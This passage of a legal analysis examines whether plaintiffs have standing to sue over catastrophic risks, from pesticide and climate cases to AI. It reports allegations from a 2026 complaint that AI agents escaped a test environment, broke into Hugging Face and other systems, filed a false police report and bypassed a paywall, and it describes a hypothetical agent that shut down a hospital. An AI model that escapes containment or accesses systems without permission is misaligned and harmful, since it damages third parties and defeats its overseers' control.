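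### How small a risk is too small?

In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, had a probability to work with, which neither court in *Sancho* had. The agency had exempted some uses of methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, from an international ban. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, argued that the agency had allowed too much. Its expert expected the extra production to cause more than 10 deaths, more than 2,000 nonfatal skin cancers and more than 700 cataracts.

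The judges first dismissed the case because they calculated the risk per year and found it trivial. By their arithmetic, the expected time until the first death among NRDC's members was about 12,000 years.

On rehearing, the expert who had built the agency's risk model told the judges that annual figures were not practical and that lifetime risk was a better measure. The pesticide industry put each person's lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer from the rule at about 1 in 200,000, and the agency put it at 1 in 129,000. At those rates, two to four of NRDC's nearly half a million members would develop cancer. The judges withdrew their first opinion and found standing, but took no position on whether a numerical approach was right. NRDC then lost on the merits because the international decisions it relied on were not enforceable in a US court.

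The pesticide rule was the same in both rulings, but the judges had moved from annual to lifetime risk and from deaths to cancers. *Standing and Probabilistic Injury* (Bradley and Young 2024) argues more generally that the probability of an injury depends on how one describes the injury, and that Article III contains no rule for choosing a description or a threshold.

A year later, a different panel of the same court was far less welcoming. In *Public Citizen, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2007), a consumer group with 130,000 members wanted a stricter rule on dashboard warnings for underinflated tires, saying the existing rule would fail to prevent several hundred injuries a year. Judge Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, accepted that a car crash is a concrete and personal injury, however many people suffer one. But he objected that the injury was not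 imminent, because nobody could say who would crash or when. Adding up 130,000 remote claims did not help, because each was still remote. If it did, he reasoned, "virtually any citizen" could challenge virtually any decision by a regulator.

Earlier rulings stopped Kavanaugh from rejecting such claims altogether. He read those rulings to require both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial risk after that increase, but gave no numbers for either. The court asked Public Citizen for more evidence and dismissed its case in 2008.

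The size of the risk does not explain why NRDC won and Public Citizen lost. If "several hundred" means 300 injuries a year among 300 million people, each person's risk was 1 in a million per year. Over 50 years that is 1 in 20,000, ten times the industry's figure in the pesticide case. It implies six or seven injuries among Public Citizen's members. The outcomes differed partly because NRDC's figures came from experts' sworn statements, while Public Citizen's appeared only in its briefs. The judges probably account for the rest. Sturkie and Logan (2011) describe repeated criticism of increased-risk claims by Judge David Sentelle, who sat on the tire case and became the court's chief judge in 2008.

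The Supreme Court then rejected one version of the argument in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009). Environmental groups argued that, because they had hundreds of thousands of members who visited forests, at least one was virtually certain to come across an unlawful timber sale. Justice Breyer and three others agreed in dissent, but the majority required the groups to identify a particular member and a particular forest. Mank (2010) expected the ruling to matter most in the Ninth Circuit, which had granted standing more readily than the D.C. Circuit in cases about procedural rights. Many leading AI companies have their headquarters in the Ninth Circuit.

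*Summers* does not necessarily rule out the NRDC approach, because most members of the forest groups would never go near the timber sale in question, whereas ozone loss exposes every NRDC member to more radiation. But adding up members' risks would not help a plaintiff who fears extinction. The cancer risks were largely independent, so among half a million members who each face a 1 in 200,000 risk, there is about a 92 percent chance that at least one falls ill. A collider disaster would kill everyone, so if its probability is 1 in 200,000, the chance that it kills at least one member of a group is also 1 in 200,000, whatever the group's size. The expected number of deaths among half a million members is 2.5 in both cases, but a judge who wants to know that somebody will be hurt would find that far less likely in the collider case.

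### Should severity count?

Some legal scholars think judges should consider the size of a harm as well as its probability. Nash (2013), in *Standing's Expected Value*, argues that anyone who faces a loss with a positive expected value (its probability multiplied by its size) has an injury in fact. If a life is worth $10 million, a 1 in 200,000 chance of death is a loss of $50, and a 1 in a billion chance is a loss of one cent. Nash would count both as injuries, leaving the rule against generalized grievances as the only obstacle. Sand (2015), in *Standing Uncertainty*, more modestly proposes that judges weigh probability and size together when deciding whether a risk is "substantial".

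*The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009), by a law professor, describes a hypothetical case in which a judge must decide whether to halt the collider. Cost-benefit analysis multiplies the harm by its probability, but it stops being useful when the harm is the loss of the planet, which outweighs almost any discount for improbability. Experts are also hard to trust, because each has a personal stake in either a physics career or their own survival. Johnson suggests that judges examine questions they can better assess, such as whether the theory behind a safety assurance might be defective, whether the scientists made mistakes, and whether bias or wishful thinking influenced them.

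These arguments apply to different stages of a lawsuit. Johnson addresses whether to grant an injunction, where the possible deaths of eight billion people plainly matter. If each person's expected loss is one cent, the total is $80 million, which would hardly justify closing a $5.84 billion machine. With a 1 in a million chance of disaster, the total is $80 billion, which would justify it. Standing concerns the plaintiff's own injury, and the most she can lose is her life and the people close to her. If she also counts everyone else's deaths, she is bringing a generalized grievance. The scale of the disaster therefore helps her less with standing than it might seem to, unless judges accept Nash's view that a one-cent loss is enough.

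Critics reply that this would open the courts to any catastrophe anyone can imagine, since a plaintiff could make up for missing evidence by alleging a bigger disaster. A supporter of the collider could likewise claim that its discoveries might one day save the planet, and sue to speed it up. It is hard to see how a judge could choose between two such claims by multiplying probability by magnitude.

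The reply is convincing against a rule with no minimum of evidence, but less so against one that requires a credible mechanism first and considers severity afterwards. Wagner might well have lost under the second rule too, given the safety review, but a judge would have had to look at the evidence. Bradley and Young would move much of the filtering to the law of remedies, so that a judge could hear the case and still refuse an injunction because the harm is too unlikely. Defendants would dislike this because they would face a longer and more expensive lawsuit before they won.

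A harm's irreversibility seems a better reason for special treatment than its size. Under the precautionary principle, governments should act while the science is uncertain, but standing doctrine makes plaintiffs wait until the danger is close. Kavanaugh thought the wait tolerable in the tire case, partly because crash victims could sue the carmaker afterwards, which nobody could do after the end of the world. Congress could write precaution into a statute, as Sancho and Wagner wished it had, but a private plaintiff would still need an injury of her own to enforce it in federal court.

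### Colliders and AI

Johnson wrote in 2009 that a judge might soon face another doomsday case, and he listed "artificially intelligent machines" among the potential threats. In his book proposal *The Black Hole Case*, Johnson (2022) argues that the law is responsible for keeping people safe from dangerous experiments, because the job of science is to explore.

An AI plaintiff has one large advantage over Wagner. CERN's experts said there was nothing to worry about, but leading AI developers have warned about their own field. In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In an interview that year, Anthropic's Dario Amodei put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilization at between 10 and 25 percent. A plaintiff can generally use a company's own statements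 as evidence against it, and a judge would find it awkward to call the plaintiff's fear fanciful if the defendant had expressed the same fear.

Even if a judge divided the 10 percent figure by 100 and attributed only a fifth of the result to the defendant, the defendant's share of the risk would be 1 in 5,000. That is 40 times the industry's cancer risk in the pesticide case.

That comparison makes the plaintiff's case look stronger than it is, though. The cancer figures came from a model that both sides used, which related a known quantity of a known chemical to a number of tumors. Amodei's figure is a personal judgment and has the same gaps as the survey in the *Cousart* complaint. Kavanaugh's test would also require the plaintiff to show that this defendant substantially increases the danger, and a developer could answer, as OpenAI did in *Hunt*, that its rivals would carry on without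 it.

The Ninth Circuit's point about control would not defeat a suit against a US developer over its own training runs, because the developer can stop them. If a foreign company or government does the training, a suit against a US agency would probably fail as Wagner's did. The plaintiff would have to sue the developer itself, and the court would need personal jurisdiction (power over that defendant). A laboratory that belongs to a foreign state might also claim immunity, as CERN did.

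Foreign projects that depend on something American fall between these cases. Suppose a US agency licenses the sale of advanced chips to a foreign laboratory, and a plaintiff challenges the license. If the chips are 5 percent of what the laboratory uses, or if it can buy similar ones elsewhere, the plaintiff would probably lose under *Lujan*. If the laboratory cannot train its model without them, cancelling the license would plausibly reduce the danger, and she has a much better argument. She would need to sue before delivery, because the agency no longer controls chips that are already in a foreign data center, just as the US government no longer controlled the magnets in Geneva. She should also check what the American contribution is for, because cutting off money for the laboratory's safety testing could leave her in more danger.

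## Massachusetts v. EPA: making a regulator act

Walter Wagner lost his appeal over the collider partly because the US government had no power to stop it. The plaintiffs in *Massachusetts v. EPA*, by contrast, said that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had power over new American cars but would not use it against global warming.

The Clean Air Act directs the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set standards for any air pollutant from new vehicles that, in its judgment, contributes to pollution that may endanger public health or welfare. In 1999 a group of private organizations asked the EPA to set standards for carbon dioxide and three other greenhouse gases. The EPA refused in 2003. It argued that the act gave it no power over those gases and that, even if it had that power, using it would be unwise while the science was uncertain. Massachusetts and eleven other states joined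 the organizations in court, and ten states took the agency's side. In *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices found that Massachusetts had standing and that the EPA had given no lawful reason for refusing. One plaintiff with standing is enough, so the Court did not consider whether the private organizations had it too.

### Lost coastline and 6 percent of emissions

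The injury was the loss of land. Massachusetts owned a substantial part of its coast, including about 53 parks, beaches and sanctuaries. According to sworn statements that the EPA did not contest, global sea levels had risen by 10 to 20 centimeters during the twentieth century, the water had begun to cover the state's land, and repairs could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Millions of other people face rising seas, but Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the majority that this did not reduce the state's own stake.

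On causation, the EPA accepted that human emissions warm the planet but argued that its refusal to regulate contributed too little to matter. Stevens replied that American transportation was a large source, having emitted more than 1.7 billion metric tons of carbon dioxide in 1999, over 6 percent of the world total. It would have ranked third among emitters if counted as a country, behind the European Union and China.

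The EPA also said that growing emissions in China and India would outweigh any American reduction. Stevens replied that agencies normally deal with large problems in steps, and that a rule against challenging small steps would block most suits against regulators. He wrote that a domestic cut would slow the growth of global emissions "no matter what happens elsewhere". He added that the EPA was promoting voluntary programs to cut emissions, which it would have been unlikely to do if it thought cuts were useless.

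In a footnote, Justice Stevens quoted lower-court rulings that a plaintiff can establish standing with a smaller increase in the probability of injury when the threatened injury is more drastic. The footnote gives some support to scholars who want judges to weigh severity, but it is a weak basis for a separate doctrine.

### The dissent

Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the four dissenters, disputed injury, causation and redressability. The sea-level forecasts ran from 20 to 70 centimeters by 2100, but the computer program that mapped the threatened land had an average error of about 30 centimeters. American vehicles produced about 4 percent of the world's greenhouse gases, and the statute covered only new vehicles. About 80 percent of emissions came from abroad, and Roberts argued that nobody could predict what foreign governments would do.

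Chief Justice Roberts's best point in dissent was that the remedy must address the injury claimed. If the injury is lost land, he argued, the plaintiff must show that new car standards would probably save land, and the majority had shown only that they would reduce warming. He summarized the majority's reasoning as "Every little bit helps, so Massachusetts can sue over any little bit."

Rough arithmetic shows how little the standards might reduce sea-level rise. If they eventually cut vehicle emissions by 30 percent, world emissions would fall by 1.2 percent. If the sea would otherwise rise by 50 centimeters, and the rise were proportional to emissions, the standards would prevent 6 millimeters of it. The rise isn't proportional to emissions, but this simplification favors the state.

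Stevens and Roberts disagreed about whether the plaintiff's injury is the risk of a loss or the loss itself. The same question determines whether stopping one AI developer out of five would help a plaintiff. Stevens found it sufficient that the order would reduce the risk of catastrophic harm "to some extent". His view favors plaintiffs in AI cases, but it doesn't automatically apply to them. Cutting emissions from American cars does not cause Chinese factories to emit more, apart from some effect through cheaper oil. If a court stops one AI developer, however, its rivals may take over its work, so a plaintiff who cites *Massachusetts* in an AI case still needs evidence about how those rivals would respond.

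### The state's status and the right to challenge a refusal

Two things made the plaintiffs' task easier than it would normally be, and both were missing when Hunt relied on the case against OpenAI.

Congress had created a right in the Clean Air Act to challenge the EPA's decisions in court, including its refusal to make a rule. Because this was a procedural right (a right to have the government follow a certain process), Massachusetts needed to show only "some possibility" that an order would prompt the agency to reconsider.

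It also mattered that Massachusetts is a state. Stevens wrote that states are entitled to "special solicitude" because they gave up powers when they joined the Union. Massachusetts cannot negotiate a climate treaty with China, and federal law might override its own car standards. Roberts objected that Congress had given states no special rights in this part of the act, and that the 1907 pollution case Stevens relied on was about remedies.

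The opinion doesn't make clear how much each feature contributed, but the state's status has since lost most of its value. Myers and Smith (2024) ask in their title whether states receive *"Special Solicitude" or "Special Hostility?"* In *United States v. Texas* (2023), Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that lower courts leave special solicitude "on the shelf". In August 2026 the justices voted 6 to 3 to dismiss a challenge by states to a presidential directive on mail-in ballots. They held that the disputed sections required and forbade nothing "of anyone outside the executive branch", according to CyberScoop's *SCOTUS tosses one of two injunctions against Trump USPS mail-in ballot rules* (2026). A state that wants a federal agency to act on AI should probably plan to meet the ordinary standing test.

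The plaintiffs won on standing, but the Court did not order the EPA to regulate. It required only a new decision, with reasons based on the statute. The agency found in 2009 that greenhouse gases endanger the public and issued its first greenhouse gas standards for cars in 2010, eleven years after the petition. It repealed the finding in 2026. *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) argues that courts are too slow for AI and that the delay is already affecting outcomes. The eleven-year wait in this case supports the claim that courts are too slow.

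### Juliana: a proven harm and no available order

In 2015, 21 young people sued the federal government in Oregon for permitting, authorizing and subsidizing fossil fuels. They asked the court to order the government to prepare a plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions and draw down carbon dioxide. They argued that the Constitution guarantees a climate capable of sustaining human life. They did not claim that any agency had broken a statute, and Crowell's *Ninth Circuit Dismisses Kids' Climate Change Lawsuit Against Federal Government* (2020) notes that they asserted no procedural right.

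In the Ninth Circuit's *Juliana v. United States* (2020), all three judges accepted that some plaintiffs had been injured. Water shortages had forced one from her home, and floods had repeatedly driven another from his. The judges also found enough evidence of causation for a trial. The United States had produced over a quarter of the world's emissions since 1850 and still produced about 15 percent, far more than the share at issue in *Massachusetts*.

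Two of the three judges nevertheless ordered the case dismissed for lack of redressability. Judge Andrew Hurwitz doubted that the plan would do enough, since the plaintiffs' own experts said the problem required transforming the energy system. His main reason for dismissal was that no federal court could order such a plan and supervise it for decades. A judge would have to decide how fast to close coal plants and who should bear the cost, without a statute defining what counted as enough.

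Judge Josephine Staton dissented. She compared the government's conduct to shutting down the only defenses against an approaching asteroid, and she thought that slowing the damage was a sufficient remedy. Lifson, Bustos and Brunstein (2020), in *Redressability of Climate Change Injuries After Juliana*, make the narrower criticism that Hurwitz contradicted *Massachusetts* by suggesting that a remedy must solve climate change. They add that this suggestion does not bind later judges, because the decision rested on the court's inability to award the remedy.

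That reading seems right, and the lack of a remedy is the harder problem for AI plaintiffs. Better evidence can show that a partial reduction matters, but it cannot turn a demand that the government control dangerous AI into an order a judge can enforce. The young plaintiffs tried to solve the problem by asking only for a declaration of their rights. The Ninth Circuit rejected that version in 2024, and the case ended when the Supreme Court declined to hear it in March 2025.

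### When the cure depends on somebody else

An order to a regulator usually helps the plaintiff only if the regulated companies then change what they do. Over the course of half a century, the Supreme Court has worked out what a plaintiff must show about such third parties.

In *Simon v. Eastern Kentucky Welfare Rights Organization* (1976), poor patients whom hospitals had turned away challenged a federal tax ruling that let hospitals keep their charitable status even if they gave only emergency care to people who could not pay. The patients argued that the old, stricter rule would push hospitals to treat them. The Court found this speculative because a hospital might give up the tax advantage to avoid the cost of free care.

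In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), by contrast, all nine justices found standing. The government planned to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. Several states argued that households with noncitizens would fail to respond, and that the undercount would cost the states federal money. The government answered that any harm would come from people who broke the law by ignoring the census. The justices reasoned that such households had long responded at lower rates and that the effect was predictable. The trial judge had found that the question would cut their response rate by 5.8 percentage points, and undercounting them by 2 percent would have been enough to cost some states money.

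In *Haaland v. Brackeen* (2023), couples who wanted to adopt Native American children challenged a federal law that gives preference to Native families. They sued federal officials, but state courts and agencies apply the preferences, so the federal officials' actions would not affect the result. The couples hoped that state judges would follow a favorable opinion. Justice Barrett replied that a court remedies an injury through its judgment, not its opinion. Otherwise, any plaintiff could establish redressability by predicting that an opinion would be persuasive.

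In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users accused federal officials of pressing platforms to take down posts about COVID-19 and elections. The platforms had restricted such posts before the officials contacted them, and had reasons of their own to continue. The officials' contacts had mostly subsided by the time of the suit. Six justices held that an injunction against the officials would leave the platforms free to keep restricting posts.

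In the latest of these cases, *Diamond Alternative Energy, LLC v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2025), fuel producers challenged the EPA's approval of California rules that required carmakers to sell more electric vehicles. They sued because they expected to sell less fuel. California argued that carmakers would make the same cars without the rules because of "surging consumer demand" for electric ones, according to ELR's *Diamond Alternative Energy v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2025). The D.C. Circuit dismissed the case because the producers had not shown what carmakers would do, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed 7–2. According to Pilchen and Bunger's *Supreme Court Clarifies Standing for Regulatory Challenges* (2025), the Court held that judges may draw "predictable, commonsense inferences" about how regulated companies behave. The producers needed no sworn statements from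 carmakers, and one extra dollar of revenue would have been enough, according to Weil's *Supreme Court Holds That Fuel Producers Have Standing* (2025).

### What makes a response predictable

Some differences between *Simon* and *Diamond* explain their opposite outcomes, even though the hospitals in *Simon*, like the carmakers in *Diamond*, were businesses with a financial incentive.

One factor is whether the law compels the third party or encourages it. The California rules ordered carmakers to change their fleets, and when such an order is lifted, companies usually move back toward what they would have done without it. The tax rule offered hospitals a benefit they could decline, and nobody knew whether it was worth more to them than free care would cost.

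The number of people whose behavior matters also affects how predictable the outcome is. It is much easier to predict that some of several million households will skip a census form than what one hospital will do with one patient. The fuel producers needed only one carmaker somewhere to sell a few more gasoline cars, while the plaintiffs in *Murthy* needed particular platforms to treat the plaintiffs' own posts differently.

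A track record helps, as it did in the census case, and so does the defendant's own behavior. In *Diamond*, Justice Kavanaugh asked why the EPA and California were defending rules that supposedly changed nothing. Justice Stevens made much the same argument about the voluntary programs in *Massachusetts*. An agency that spends money testing AI models will find it hard to tell a judge that its tests don't affect what developers release.

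Justice Jackson wrote a dissent in *Diamond* that Dewey (2025), in *Quick Take*, calls sharp. She feared the case would strengthen the impression that the Court is more welcoming to wealthy interests than to others. Whether she is right depends on what lower courts do next. If judges may use common sense to predict how carmakers will respond to a rule, they should be able to use it to predict how an AI developer would respond to a failed safety test.

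### Three limits on suits over inaction

A plaintiff with perfect standing can still lose because the agency was free to do nothing. The main cases concern different kinds of inaction.

*Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) arose when prisoners on death row asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against states that used drugs for lethal injection, since the agency had not approved the drugs for that purpose. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that judges ordinarily cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. An agency has to choose which violations to pursue with its limited staff. A plaintiff can overcome this presumption against review if the statute tells the agency when it must act.

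In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), an environmental group argued that the Bureau of Land Management was failing to protect possible wilderness areas from off-road vehicles. The Administrative Procedure Act lets judges compel action that an agency has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed", which the Court read to cover only discrete actions that the law requires. A general duty to look after the land did not qualify, because a judge who enforced it would end up managing the land. Even where a specific duty exists, a judge can order the agency to act but usually cannot tell it what to decide.

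*United States v. Texas* (2023) made the enforcement rule a rule about standing. Texas and Louisiana challenged federal guidelines that prioritized arresting some groups of immigrants over others. The trial judge found that the policy cost Texas money, but the Supreme Court still ruled against the states, eight to one. Five of the eight reasoned that nobody has a legally recognized interest in the government's arrest or prosecution of someone else. They left room for exceptions, such as when an agency abandons enforcement altogether, and distinguished *Massachusetts* because it involved a refusal to make a rule.

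Petitions for rules remain the most promising way around these limits. Any interested person may ask a federal agency to issue, change or repeal a rule, and an agency that refuses must explain why. Stevens noted that refusals to make rules are rarer than decisions not to enforce and more likely to depend on a question of law. Judges can therefore review them, though with great deference. If the agency does not answer, the delay may itself be unlawful. In *CLC v. FEC* (2026), a U.S. district judge ruled that the Federal Election Commission had unreasonably delayed deciding a petition that had been pending for years. The plaintiffs had sued in October 2023, so they spent more than two years in court to establish only that the commission owed them an answer.

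Suits are stronger when the statute sets a deadline. Bloomberg Law's *Advocacy Group Sues EPA for Failing to Propose Asbestos Rule* (2026) reports that an asbestos group sued the EPA in April 2026 under a law that requires the agency to propose a rule once it has found that a chemical poses an unreasonable risk. Proposing a rule is the kind of discrete, required step that a plaintiff must identify under *Norton*.

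### A citizen sues over an untested model

Suppose Meridian, the fictional developer whose agent shut down Lakeside Hospital, is about to release a new model. Carol Weiss has dialysis three times a week at Hillcrest, which runs the same software as Lakeside. She learns that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that examines some models before release, has not tested this one. She asks a federal judge to order a test.

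Under present law she would almost certainly lose because the center has no duty to test. The center examines models that companies provide, with safeguards reduced or removed, to look for national-security risks (TecnoAndroid, *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale*). The White House framework for reviewing models, finished in August 2026, is officially voluntary. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, writes for the nonprofit Protect Democracy that the process has no legislation behind it. So Weiss cannot point to anything the law requires, and her claim would fail under *Norton*. If she instead challenged the government's failure to act against Meridian, *Heckler* and *United States v. Texas* would be obstacles.

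A petition asking the Commerce Department to make testing compulsory would not help her much either, because the department can issue such a rule only if a statute gives it the power. The petitioners in *Massachusetts* could rely on the Clean Air Act, under which EPA "shall" set standards for new-vehicle emissions that it judges contribute to dangerous air pollution.

Now suppose that Congress requires the center to test every frontier model before release and lets it hold a model back until the developer fixes serious flaws. Weiss can now sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, because the duty is specific enough and patients who depend on computer networks are plainly among the people the law protects. The government might call testing a form of enforcement, but a mandatory test is very different from a discretionary arrest.

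Weiss still needs an injury. Her treatment at Hillcrest gives her a personal stake that a worried neighbor lacks. Her procedural right eases the requirements of immediacy and redressability, but the Supreme Court said in *Summers* that such a right is not enough without a concrete interest behind it. The D.C. Circuit, which hears many suits against federal agencies, ruled in *Florida Audubon Society v. Bentsen* (1996) that the missing procedure must make the plaintiff's injury substantially probable. Weiss would therefore need the same evidence of risk as Hillcrest would, and the earlier shutdown at Lakeside is a good start.

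Traceability and redressability depend on what a test would change. Suppose the untested model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of shutting Hillcrest down for several days in its first year, and a test would find the flaw half the time.

| What the center can do with a failed test | Weiss's risk in the first year |
|---|---|
| No test takes place | 10 in 10,000 |
| It holds the model back until Meridian fixes the flaw | 5 in 10,000 |
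| It can only report the flaw, and Meridian fixes it in 80 percent of cases | 6 in 10,000 |
| It can only report the flaw, and Meridian releases the model anyway | 10 in 10,000 |

If the center can hold the model back, the case resembles Justice Scalia's example in *Lujan*. A person living beside the site of a dam that needs a federal license can sue over a missing environmental study, although nobody knows whether the study would stop the dam. If the center can only report flaws, the outcome depends on Meridian, and the third-party cases apply. Weiss would argue from *Diamond* that a company with a warning in its files will usually fix the problem, since it would otherwise face lawsuits and lose customers. Meridian's past responses to failed tests would be her best evidence. The government would cite *Murthy* and say that Meridian has its own reasons to release quickly.

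Timing may be as much of a problem as any of this. Once Meridian has released the model, a pre-release test is impossible, and the government would argue that her case is moot. Judges sometimes make an exception for disputes that recur but always end too soon for a ruling. If Weiss can prove that the center routinely skips tests, she would do better to challenge that practice and ask for an order that covers Meridian's next release. She should ask only that the center run the tests the statute describes, because asking the judge to design a proper testing program would raise the same problem as in *Juliana*.

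### Suits against US agencies in 2026

In the closest real case, Protect Democracy sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments on September 1, 2026, for records about the framework. Its *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the executive branch now decides, almost entirely in secret, which models companies may release, when and to whom. The group wanted the text of the framework, the names of the participants and the legal authority for it.

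Standing is easy to establish in such a case. The Freedom of Information Act gives anyone a right to request federal records, and if an agency refuses a request, the requester has an injury that an order to hand over the records would cure. The requester doesn't have to show that AI is dangerous or that a developer would behave differently.

Getting the records is harder. A White House spokesperson said even unclassified material is not something "we are going to broadcast to everyone", according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

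## Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic: nonprofits in a state court

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued five AI developers in San Francisco Superior Court, a California trial court. They want the court to stop the companies from building AI more capable than what they already have. The plaintiffs are Irreplaceable Education Fund, the child-safety group Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI, and Public Citizen, the consumer group that lost the tire-warning case in the D.C. Circuit. The defendants are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX Super Intelligence, SpaceX's AI unit.

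Tamlyn Hunt made a similar request in federal court and lost because he had no injury of his own. The nonprofits sued in state court, where Article III does not apply, under a state statute whose standing rule is mostly about money. That may well get them a hearing, but any judge would find it hard to write the order they want.

### What the nonprofits want

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with incidents AI agents have already caused. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's agents also tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and got into an Australian government healthcare database. Anthropic's models sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach vote-count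 data in Georgia. The nonprofits bringing the suit were not victims of any of these incidents.

The complaint then cites the companies' own warnings. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, remarked in 2015 that AI would probably end the world, but that "there will be great companies created" in the meantime. The remark is weak evidence because it is eleven years old and at least partly a joke. Anthropic's statement to investors that week is more useful. Anthropic wrote that a catastrophic AI incident might do more harm than the entire insurance industry could underwrite, and companies write such filings carefully because they can be sued for misleading investors. Anthropic could answer that lawyers write the risk section of a share offering to list everything that might conceivably go wrong.

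According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the order would bar each company from developing or deploying AI systems more capable than its most capable system on the day of the complaint, November 12. It would also bar each company from using AI systems to autonomously conduct or direct research toward more capable ones. Under this wording, a company could keep selling its existing products and could release a new model no better than its best one on that date, so the news reports that described a halt to all new models went too far.

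### Five practices and one claim

The nonprofits call five practices unlawful, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026):

- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors
- developing artificial general intelligence (AI about as able as humans across most tasks) or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
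- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

All five belong to a single claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, as Nagle noted in *Just the Docs*, written for the website Just Security. Despite its name, the law covers more than competition between businesses and prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice.

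The word "unlawful" in California's Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff borrow a duty from almost any other law. The California Supreme Court explained in *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999) that a business that breaks another statute also breaks the Unfair Competition Law. The other statute need not give private persons a right to sue. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), the court let a private group sue shops for selling cigarettes to minors, although only prosecutors could enforce the criminal law that banned those sales. This makes the Unfair Competition Law attractive to anyone who wants to sue over an AI safety duty that a legislature has left to the state to enforce.

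The word "unfair" also covers conduct that no statute forbids. Judges disagree about the test when the plaintiff is not a competitor. Some require the plaintiff to tie the claim to a policy that the legislature has declared, while others weigh a practice's harm against its usefulness. The nonprofits seem to have prepared for the first test. Athrappully (2026) reported in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* that they rely on California's policies of promoting safe frontier AI, preventing businesses from creating public nuisances and protecting computers from unauthorized access. The obvious source for the AI policy is SB 53, a 2025 law that only the state attorney general may enforce.

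The hacking practice has the strongest legal basis because California has a computer-crime statute and the nonprofits can point to actual break-ins. The companies may answer that the statute punishes people who knowingly enter a system without permission, and that no employee told the agents to do it. The nonprofits cite AB 316, which bars a developer from arguing in its defense that its AI acted autonomously, but a judge would still have to decide what the company knew.

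No statute prohibits developing artificial general intelligence, so the claim against that practice rests on public nuisance and on the word "unfair". If the nonprofits prove only that agents hacked other people's computers, the natural remedy is an order to contain those agents properly, since a freeze would leave them in use. Existing law gives the nonprofits the weakest basis for challenging the practices that would justify a freeze.

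### Public nuisance without a special injury

California's Civil Code defines a nuisance as anything that harms health or interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property. A nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once. Matthew Platkin, the former New Jersey attorney general who filed the suit, said the companies create a public nuisance by "knowingly developing and deploying AI systems that pose catastrophic risk", according to Common Dreams.

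Normally a city or the state sues over a public nuisance. The Civil Code lets a private person do so only if the nuisance is "specially injurious to himself, but not otherwise". Traditionally the plaintiff's harm has to differ in kind from the public's. If a landslide from a quarry blocks a road, every driver loses time, but the owner of a shop that customers can no longer reach has a special injury. Hugging Face would probably meet this test because it suffered a break-in. A nonprofit that fears extinction would not, because its injury is the same as everyone else's.

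The nonprofits avoid the special-injury rule by treating nuisance as the unlawful practice that the Unfair Competition Law borrows. The defendants will argue that this makes the words "but not otherwise" meaningless. They have some support in *Cel-Tech*, which also prevents a plaintiff from using the Unfair Competition Law to get around a rule that bars the claim. The nonprofits can reply that the Civil Code limits suits for nuisance, not suits for unfair competition, and that the cigarette ban gave private groups no right to sue either. The question is close because the nuisance rule expressly excludes most private suits, while the cigarette ban merely did not mention them.

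The best precedent for the underlying theory is *People v. ConAgra* (2017), in which a California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against three companies that, or whose predecessors, had promoted lead paint for the inside of homes while knowing that it was dangerous. The paint was legal when they promoted it. The nonprofits have collected executives' warnings to prove the same kind of knowledge. But local governments brought the lead paint case, the paint was already in the houses, and the remedy was money to remove it. The case took 19 years from the first complaint to the final settlement.

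In *In re Firearm Cases* (2005), California cities sued gun makers for nuisance and unfair competition and lost because they could not link the makers' business practices to criminals' access to guns. AI developers will cite that ruling when the feared harm depends on a terrorist or hacker misusing a model. It helps them less when an AI agent escapes by itself, since no criminal's act comes between the developer's conduct and the harm.

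A nuisance must also be unreasonable. In *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, a commentary on the complaint, Hetzscholdt (2026) objects that the nonprofits treat incomplete understanding of AI models as an inability to control them. He points out that people use aircraft and drugs even though nobody can predict everything they will do. The point is fair, but aircraft and drugs need a regulator's approval before sale and frontier models do not, so a judge could accept the comparison and still think it favors the nonprofits.

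### Lost money or property

Until 2004 anyone could sue under California's Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the public. Some lawyers abused this by suing thousands of small businesses over trivial violations and then offering to settle. In November 2004 voters passed Proposition 64, which limits private suits to a person who "has suffered injury in fact and has lost money or property" because of the unfair practice. The attorney general and local prosecutors can still sue without having lost anything themselves.

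The plaintiff's loss can be small, and it does not limit the scope of the court's order. The California Supreme Court confirmed in *McGill v. Citibank* (2017) that a private plaintiff who meets the test may seek an injunction that protects the public at large. So a plaintiff who has lost a few hundred dollars can seek relief on behalf of everyone in California, and the federal objection to generalized grievances would not stop them.

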